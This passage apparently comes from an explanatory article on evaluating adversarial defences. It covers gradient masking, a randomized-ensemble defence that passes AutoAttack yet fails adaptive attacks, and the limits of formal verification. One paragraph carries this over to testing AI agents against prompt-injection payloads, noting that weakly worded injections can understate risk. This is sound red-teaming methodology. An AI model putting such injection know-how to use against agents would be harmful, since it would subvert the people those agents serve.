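| "Ensemble everything everywhere" | Masked gradients | Binarization test | Attack with unlimited ε |
| First critique of that defence | Perturbations too large | Measuring the saved images | Positive controls |

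Attacking an undefended network is the most familiar control, but it misses most of the classifier faults described here because they appear only when the attack is run against the defence. Testers can find delivery faults in logs, which usually take little effort to keep. To detect a failed search, they need either a control with the defence in place or a different attack for comparison.

### What a passed check leaves open

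Passing the binarization test shows that the attack can find the weakness the tester planted, but the defence's real weaknesses may be harder to find. Because the test replaces the model's last layer, it also misses any masking the original layer caused, except for the effect of the logits' size, which the test tries to preserve. A defence without a standard last layer, such as one that compares an image with its nearest neighbours, needs its own version of the test.

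A defence can also score well under AutoAttack but fail against a better attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a defence that chooses at random between several networks. The defence kept 90.8% accuracy under the full AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Randomness alone doesn't explain AutoAttack's failure, because even ordinary PGD was extremely effective against random ensembles of networks with only standard training. The defended networks also had no rounding or compression step that would have suggested gradient masking.

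A designer could unintentionally make all of AutoAttack's methods fail together. This may happen if random choices defeat the query-only attack and another component masks the gradients. An attacker who knows about both can average over the random choices and replace the masking component.

Checks on agents have similar limits. Even if a tester confirms that every payload arrived, that the agent can carry out the attacker's goal and that the scorer recognises success, the payloads may still be poorly worded, like the unrevised injections in BrowseSafe++.

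A mathematical proof can avoid the problem of weak attacks by showing that no perturbation within ε changes the network's prediction. However, Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs usually cover only a specific set of images and often require too much computation for even modestly sized networks. The software that checks them can also have bugs, and Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed some in three established verification programs.

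Carlini and colleagues conclude that independent re-evaluation would be worthwhile even if every defence paper ran all of their tests. In 2019 they counted about one paper re-evaluating defences for every ten proposing new ones. Such work was slow partly because code was missing. For their 2018 study of the ICLR defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.
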